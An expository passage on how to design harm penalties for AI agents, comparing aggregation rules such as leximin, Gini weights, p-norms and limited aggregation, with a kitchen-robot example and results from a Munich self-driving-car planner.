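A designer can avoid these training problems by replacing exact leximin with a penalty that gives the largest loss the most weight and every other loss some weight. This penalty is a single number, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train on it at the end of each episode. It also fixes the near-tie failure, because a tiny change in Ana's loss changes the penalty only slightly. However, it is hard to decide how much weight the other losses should have.

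### Adding a share of the total

The simplest mixture adds a fraction ε of the total loss to the largest loss:

penalty = largest loss + ε · total loss

At a caring coefficient of 1, option A scores 10 − 10ε, B scores 11 − 91ε and C scores 12 − 80ε. A beats B once ε exceeds 1/81, or about 0.012, and beats C once ε exceeds 1/35, or about 0.029. At ε = 0.1, A scores 9, B scores 1.9 and C scores 4.

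The rule satisfies strong Pareto for any ε above zero, because an extra loss always raises the total. But a small ε gives a single bystander little protection. In the shortcut test, where the robot gains 1 by harming Ben while Ana loses 10 regardless, a maximin robot imposes a loss of up to 11 on Ben, and a robot with ε = 0.1 still imposes up to 10. The rule does much better when the shortcut harms all nine of the other students equally, because their losses add up and the robot imposes at most about 1.1 on each. Raising β also helps under this rule, because β multiplies the smaller losses too.

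The fraction ε also limits how much harm the robot will do to others for Ana's sake. Sparing her one unit lowers the largest loss by 1 and the total by 1, which takes 1 + ε off the penalty. Each unit of harm to the others adds ε. As long as Ana still has the largest loss, the robot therefore accepts at most

1 + 1/ε

units of harm to others for each unit it spares her. At ε = 1/35 the limit is 36, which is the ratio between A and C. At ε = 0.1 it is 11, and at ε = 0.25 it is 5.

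This limit creates a problem in Scanlon's transmitter room, where Jones loses 100 if nobody frees him and each viewer loses 0.01 if somebody does. At ε = 0.1, the robot leaves him there if there are more than about 110,000 viewers, compared with 10,000 under the summed penalty. If the penalty uses the average loss instead of the total, the robot frees Jones however many viewers there are. But if two people are trapped and the robot can free only one, the largest loss is 100 either way. The choice then depends on the average loss, and the robot frees nobody if there are more than 10,000 viewers.

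### Weights that fall with rank

A generalized Gini penalty sorts the losses from largest to smallest and gives each position its own weight:

penalty = w₁ · L₍₁₎ + w₂ · L₍₂₎ + … + wₙ · L₍ₙ₎

This penalty sorts the losses from largest to smallest and gives each one a weight no larger than the one before it. Equal weights give the summed penalty, and a weight of 1 followed by zeros gives the maximin penalty. Adding a share ε of the total loss to the largest loss also fits this scheme, with weights of 1 + ε, ε, ε and so on. Alamdari and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a considerate agent could use larger caring coefficients for people with lower expected returns. Their version sorts people by how well off they are, so a designer who wants to penalize losses has to sort by loss instead.

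If the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, the penalty is 10 for A, about 19.0 for B and about 16.0 for C. The scores are then 10, about 2.0 and about 4.0, so A has the highest score.

These weights always add up to less than 2, so the penalty never reaches twice the largest loss. The robot therefore frees Jones whatever the size of the audience, and it also frees one of two trapped people. It rejects C because a loss of 8 for everyone is too close to a loss of 10 for Ana alone. But it would accept a dinner at which everyone lost 4.9, whether there were ten students or a thousand, because the rule limits the size of the losses it will spread but not the number of people who bear them.

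If each weight is r times the one before, the robot will harm a large group to spare one person when each group member's loss is below about (1 − r) times that person's loss. In the kitchen example, A beats B when r is above about 0.1 and beats C when r is above about 0.2.

The disadvantage of halving is that the weights soon become tiny. The tenth-largest loss counts for 1/512 of its size, so once the robot has harmed nine students, harming a tenth adds almost nothing to the penalty. At r = 0.9 the tenth weight is 0.39, which protects the tenth student much better. But the robot then spreads one person's loss across a large group only if each member would lose less than a tenth as much. The right weights also depend on the size of the group, since duplicating everyone can reverse the rule's ranking of two options.

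### Training on Gini welfare

In 2026, Siddique and colleagues trained agents to maximize a generalized Gini function of benefits rather than losses. The agents managed two interacting endangered species, gathered three kinds of resource on a grid, and chose advertisements for seven products. The researchers adapted an algorithm called Envelope, which maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives, to maximize Gini welfare instead. They built three versions: a basic one, one that also keeps track of the rewards so far, and one that does this and can choose actions at random.

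All three versions scored higher on Gini welfare than the existing methods in every domain, as one would hope, since that is what they maximize. Siddique and colleagues also measured hypervolume, which is larger when a set of policies covers a wider range of good trade-offs. Each domain has its own scale:

| Method | Species (ten thousands) | Resources (hundred thousands) | Advertising (billions) |
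|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope (weighted sum) | 2.35 | 17.51 | 10.55 |
| Gini, basic | 2.22 | 16.92 | 10.45 |
| Gini, with memory | 2.34 | 20.38 | 10.51 |
| Gini, with memory and random choice | 2.91 | 24.40 | 10.62 |

Replacing the weighted sum with Gini welfare lowered the hypervolume slightly in all three domains, though by less than the variation between runs. The improvements came with memory and randomization. In advertising, the differences were far too small to be meaningful.

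Siddique and colleagues use an example to show why an agent should count what users have already received. Two users have received 10 and 0 so far, and the agent can now give them either 0 and 10 or 5 and 5. The score gives a weight of 0.8 to whoever has less and 0.2 to whoever has more. If the agent counts only what it gives now, the equal split scores 5 and the unequal one 2. If it also counts what the users already have, the unequal split leaves both with 10 and scores 10, while the equal split leaves them with 15 and 5 and scores 7. Similarly, a kitchen robot that works every evening should count each person's losses from earlier evenings.

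The benefit of randomization is more doubtful. Siddique and colleagues apply the Gini function to expected returns, so it rewards lotteries, as a penalty on the largest expected loss does. With the halving weights, tossing a coin to decide whether Ana or Ben loses 10 lowers the penalty from 10 to 7.5. Calculating the penalty from the actual losses at the end of each episode removes this reduction.

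Dodwadmath and Maghsudi (2025), in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a mediator that decides which agent moves first. The mediator's goal in all their experiments was to maximize the lowest return, but they note that Gini welfare could easily replace this objective. In one of their examples, the agent that leads gets 2 and the other gets 1. Over ten rounds, a permanent leader would get 20 and the follower 10, while taking turns would give each 15. The total is 30 either way, so maximizing the lowest return doesn't reduce it. We therefore can't tell from a game like this whether Gini welfare is the better objective, and Siddique and colleagues didn't compare their methods with an agent trained on the lowest return alone. Researchers have shown so far that agents can learn from a Gini function, but not that it protects people better than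 maximin does.

### Raising each loss to a power

Another mixture is the p-norm:

penalty = (L₁ᵖ + L₂ᵖ + … + Lₙᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the summed penalty, and as p grows it approaches the largest loss. The scores at β = 1 are:

| p | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −70 | −60 |
| 2 | 10 | −7.8 | −5.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 10 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

A beats C when p is below about 10.3 and beats B when p is below about 12.7. A designer who picks a high power to approximate the maximum therefore gets the same choice as under maximin.

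Under this rule, one loss of M is as bad as (M/y)ᵖ losses of y. At p = 2, Jones's hour of shocks is as bad as a hundred million viewers each missing fifteen minutes of football. At p = 3, it is as bad as a trillion viewers missing them. So a power of 3 favors rescuing Jones even if everyone on Earth is watching, and it still rejects C. This should probably satisfy a designer, though not a philosopher who thinks that no number of viewers could outweigh Jones's pain.

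The root in the formula weakens the protection against smaller losses. At p = 2, taking 1 from Ben adds 1 to the penalty if nobody else has lost anything, but only 0.05 if Ana has lost 10. At p = 3, it adds only 0.003 in the second case. This is a milder form of the fault in maximin, where losses smaller than the largest add nothing to the penalty.

The designer can remove it by leaving out the root:

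penalty = (L₁ᵖ + L₂ᵖ + … + Lₙᵖ) / 10ᵖ⁻¹

Dividing keeps the penalty for a single loss of 10 at 10. This version ranks harms in the same order as the p-norm, but the amount Ben's loss adds no longer depends on Ana's loss. At p = 2, his loss of 1 always adds 0.1, and the scores for A, B and C are 10, −61.9 and −44. The penalty rises steeply for losses above the reference value, here 10, so the designer should choose that value with the worst plausible loss in mind.

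### Counting only comparable losses

Many people believe that preventing enough cases of paralysis could matter more than saving one life, but that preventing headaches, however many, never could. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) defends a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims, which fits both judgments. Mann (2026) describes such views as a middle ground between aggregation and non-aggregation.

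In *On Limited Aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) sets out how the principle works. Everyone who would be better off under an option has a claim to it, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. The agent then adds up the claims that count and chooses the option with the larger total.

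In the choice between A and C, the other nine students' claims of 8 each easily outweigh Ana's claim of 2, even if hers is strengthened somewhat because she is worse off. Between A and B, nine students have claims to A and nobody has a claim to B. In the transmitter room, the viewers' claims are too weak to count against Jones's. So the principle gives the answer most people want in all three cases.

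It is much harder to turn into a penalty. A natural attempt is to add up only the losses at least half as large as the largest one. With β = 1, the scores are 10 for A, −70 for B and −60 for C, the same as under the summed penalty, because every loss in B and C is large enough to count. In the transmitter room, an agent with this penalty fails to rescue Jones if there are more than 10,000 viewers, because once he is free, the viewers' losses are the largest left and they all count.

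A worse problem appears when Ana loses 10 and the other nine lose 5 each. All the losses count, so the penalty is 55. If the robot takes another 0.1 from Ana, the others' losses are less than half of hers and stop counting, so the penalty drops to 10.1. The penalty is still 10.1 if the robot also takes another 0.02 from each of the nine. This penalty can therefore reward an action that makes everybody worse off, so it violates even weak Pareto, which maximin satisfies.

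Tomlin found a similar problem in the philosophical version. Suppose ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, but mild impairments are too minor to count against a death. A lifeboat crew can save a hundred people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, and sets off towards the hundred. Then the crew learns that a dying person is with the hundred. If a claim counts only when it is comparable to the strongest claim on either side, the hundred mild claims no longer count. The ten severe claims outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn around and save the ten instead of the group with the dying person.

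The crew could instead compare each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side, but then it can treat identical claims differently. Suppose one person faces death and ten others face severe impairment, and the ten win narrowly. Then one person with a mild impairment joins the side of the dying person, and a billion such people join the side of the ten. The single new claim could reverse the decision, because the crew compares it with a severe impairment and counts it, but compares the billion with a death and ignores them.

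Adding a third group also creates a cycle. Ten severe impairments outweigh one death, and a hundred mild impairments outweigh the ten severe ones, but the death outweighs the hundred mild ones. Tomlin accepts the usual reply that the presence of a dying person changes what the agent can respectfully do. This reply doesn't help with the lifeboat, since turning away from dying people hardly respects them. Even if the cycle is morally acceptable, no penalty can reproduce it.

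Defenders have responded by changing how they weigh claims against each other. Mann's *The relevance view* defends and extends Voorhoeve's principle in answer to Tomlin. Hart's *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* (2022) describes a method by Aart van Gils and Tomlin that matches claims in sequence. Once claims on the other side have balanced the strongest one, the strongest remaining claim becomes the new standard. In the lifeboat case, balancing the dying person's claim takes most or all of the ten severe claims. The hundred mild claims then count, and the boat continues on its course.

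Joe Horton argued that every rule of this kind faces a fatal dilemma. Hart (2024) replies in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* with a set of hospital cases. In these cases, five lost limbs outweigh a death and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia, but lost fingers don't count against a death.

Some ways of matching claims produce an absurd result. A hospital chooses to help one dying patient rather than a thousand people who will each lose a finger. Then a hundred patients facing paraplegia join the dying patient's ward, and five facing the loss of a limb join the other ward. If the rule matches the limbs against the death and the fingers against the paraplegia, the hospital switches to helping the other ward, even though the dying patient's ward gained more patients with worse conditions. Hart agrees that this is unacceptable and concludes that a sound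 rule has to match the claims differently.

The other half of the dilemma is unavoidable. When the hospital makes the two decisions separately, the lost limbs outweigh the death and the lost fingers outweigh the paraplegia. If it merges the decisions, a rule that avoids the absurd switch must save the dying patient and the hundred facing paraplegia, even though their claims were outweighed in the separate decisions. Hart argues that this is acceptable because claims can interact, just as a football team with weaker individual players can win by playing well together.

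That is awkward for a robot that makes many decisions, though it may satisfy a philosopher. The robot would have to know whether Monday's dinner and Tuesday's are one choice or two, and the answer could change whom it harms. A designer who likes the verdicts of limited aggregation can get most of them from halving weights or a power of about 3. With either method, the robot rescues Jones and rejects C, and it is never rewarded for additional harm.

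### The Munich planner

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich tried a mixture of rules in traffic. In *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a self-driving car generates many possible trajectories several times a second and calculates the risk that each one creates for every road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the estimated harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm depends on the speeds, the masses and the angle of impact, and on whether a person has a vehicle around them. The cost of a trajectory combines four terms:

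- **Average risk:** the sum of everyone's risks divided by the number of road users.
- **Equality:** the average difference between two road users' risks, over all pairs.
- **Greatest harm:** the most severe harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk of people who help to create it, for example by breaking traffic rules. The discount is never complete, so the car always gives their safety some weight.

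The first three terms can also score the kitchen options, if the losses are certain and each term has a weight of 1:

| Option | Average loss | Average difference | Largest loss | Cost | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 10 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 10 | 19.3 | 1.7 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

A wins, but equal weights can still lead to leveling down. If nine students lose 10 each and Ben loses nothing, the average loss, the average difference between two people's losses and the largest loss add up to 9 + 2 + 10 = 21. If Ben also loses 10, the sum falls to 10 + 0 + 10 = 20. The robot would therefore harm Ben without helping anyone, as it would under the group penalty of Beckers and colleagues. Harming the least-harmed person by 1 adds 1/n to the average loss and takes up to 2/n off the average difference. The designer can rule out leveling down by keeping the weight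 on the average difference below half the weight on the average loss.

The Munich researchers ran the planner with equal weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous. They left out the responsibility term because the other road users followed fixed paths and couldn't react to the car. Compared with a planner that minimized only the car's risk, the mixture created similar risks for the car and lower risks for everyone else, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

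That comparison doesn't separate the effects of the three terms, but Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran each of them alone. The thesis also tested a mixture with weights of 0.53 for average risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for greatest harm. The figures below are the total harm from all the accidents in the 2,000 scenarios:

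| Planner | Own car | All other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |
| Weighted mixture | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |

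The greatest-harm planner did almost as much damage as a planner that ignored risk altogether. It also did badly at protecting the worst off, which is the purpose of a maximin rule, since it exposed individual road users to higher risks than the average-risk or equality planner did. This is probably because it ignores how likely each harm is, so it will accept a probable collision to avoid a slightly worse one that almost certainly won't happen. These results are strong evidence against judging an action by its worst possible outcome, which Harsanyi also criticized in his example of the flight to Chicago. They are much weaker evidence against a penalty on the largest expected loss, which no planner in the table used.

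The equality planner was the best for pedestrians and cyclists. Compared with the average-risk planner, it reduced their harm by 0.69 but raised everyone else's by about 6.0, or nearly 9 units of added harm for each unit prevented.

The mixture came close to the average-risk planner in every column. Its total harm was 0.31 higher and its harm to pedestrians and cyclists 0.08 lower, but a few accidents could reverse these differences, so there is little sign that the two extra terms helped. A cap on risk had a larger effect. When the car had to reject any trajectory with a risk above one in 100,000 if a safer one existed, the mixture's total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. Tightening the cap to one in a million raised the total to 12.73, perhaps because slowing down is dangerous when the other cars in the simulation never brake.

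### Choosing a rule and its parameter

The table compares the rules on the faults tested for earlier. "Comparable losses only" is the penalty that ignores any loss below half the largest.

| Rule | Does Ben's loss count if Ana loses 10 anyway? | What limits harm to many to spare one? | Can more harm lower the penalty? | Is Jones freed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed penalty | In full | One unit per unit spared | No | Only if the audience is below 10,000 |
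| Maximin penalty | Not until it passes 10 | Nothing | No | Always |
| Leximin | Only to break ties | Nothing | No | Always |
| Largest loss plus ε times the total | At a rate of ε | 1 + 1/ε units per unit spared | No | Up to about 110,000 viewers at ε = 0.1 |
| Gini weights that halve | At half weight or less | The size of each loss, not the number of people | No | Always |
| p-norm, p = 3 | Slightly | Both size and number | No | Up to a trillion viewers |
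| Comparable losses only | In full from 5 upwards | Nothing, for losses below half the largest | Yes | Only if the audience is below 10,000 |
| Munich terms, equal weights | In part | Mostly the size of each loss | Yes | Always |

To set the parameter, the designer can ask the people affected to compare outcomes. Geisslinger did this online with nine choices between pairs of risky outcomes, and used the answers of 247 people to calculate the weights for the planner. Some combination of the three terms fitted all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% if they had answered at random. But their preferred weights varied widely, so an average can hide a lot of disagreement. Most participants were also men, in their twenties, or German.

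In the kitchen, one question is enough to fix the parameter of each rule: how much would all ten students have to lose for it to be as bad as Ana losing 10 alone? If the answer is 5 each, then ε is 0.125, the Gini weights should halve at each step, and p is about 3.3. The three rules then agree about ten students, but they disagree about larger groups. The next table gives the loss per person that each rule treats as equivalent to a single loss of 10:

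| Number of students | Largest loss plus 0.125 times the total | Gini weights that halve | p-norm, p = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.8 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 5 | 1.2 |

A second question, about a hundred students, can therefore help in choosing between the rules. Someone who still answers 5 thinks the number of students hardly matters and should use Gini weights, while someone who answers 0.8 thinks it matters almost as much as it does in a sum. For a robot that always serves the same ten students, adding a share of the total is probably the best choice because it is the easiest to explain and check.

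The designer should set β last, because the mixed penalties differ in size. At ε = 0.125 the penalty for A is 11.25 rather than 10, so the robot stops cooking once β passes about 1.8 instead of 2. Any severe loss, such as an allergic reaction, still needs a separate cap, because under every rule in the table a large enough task reward outweighs it.
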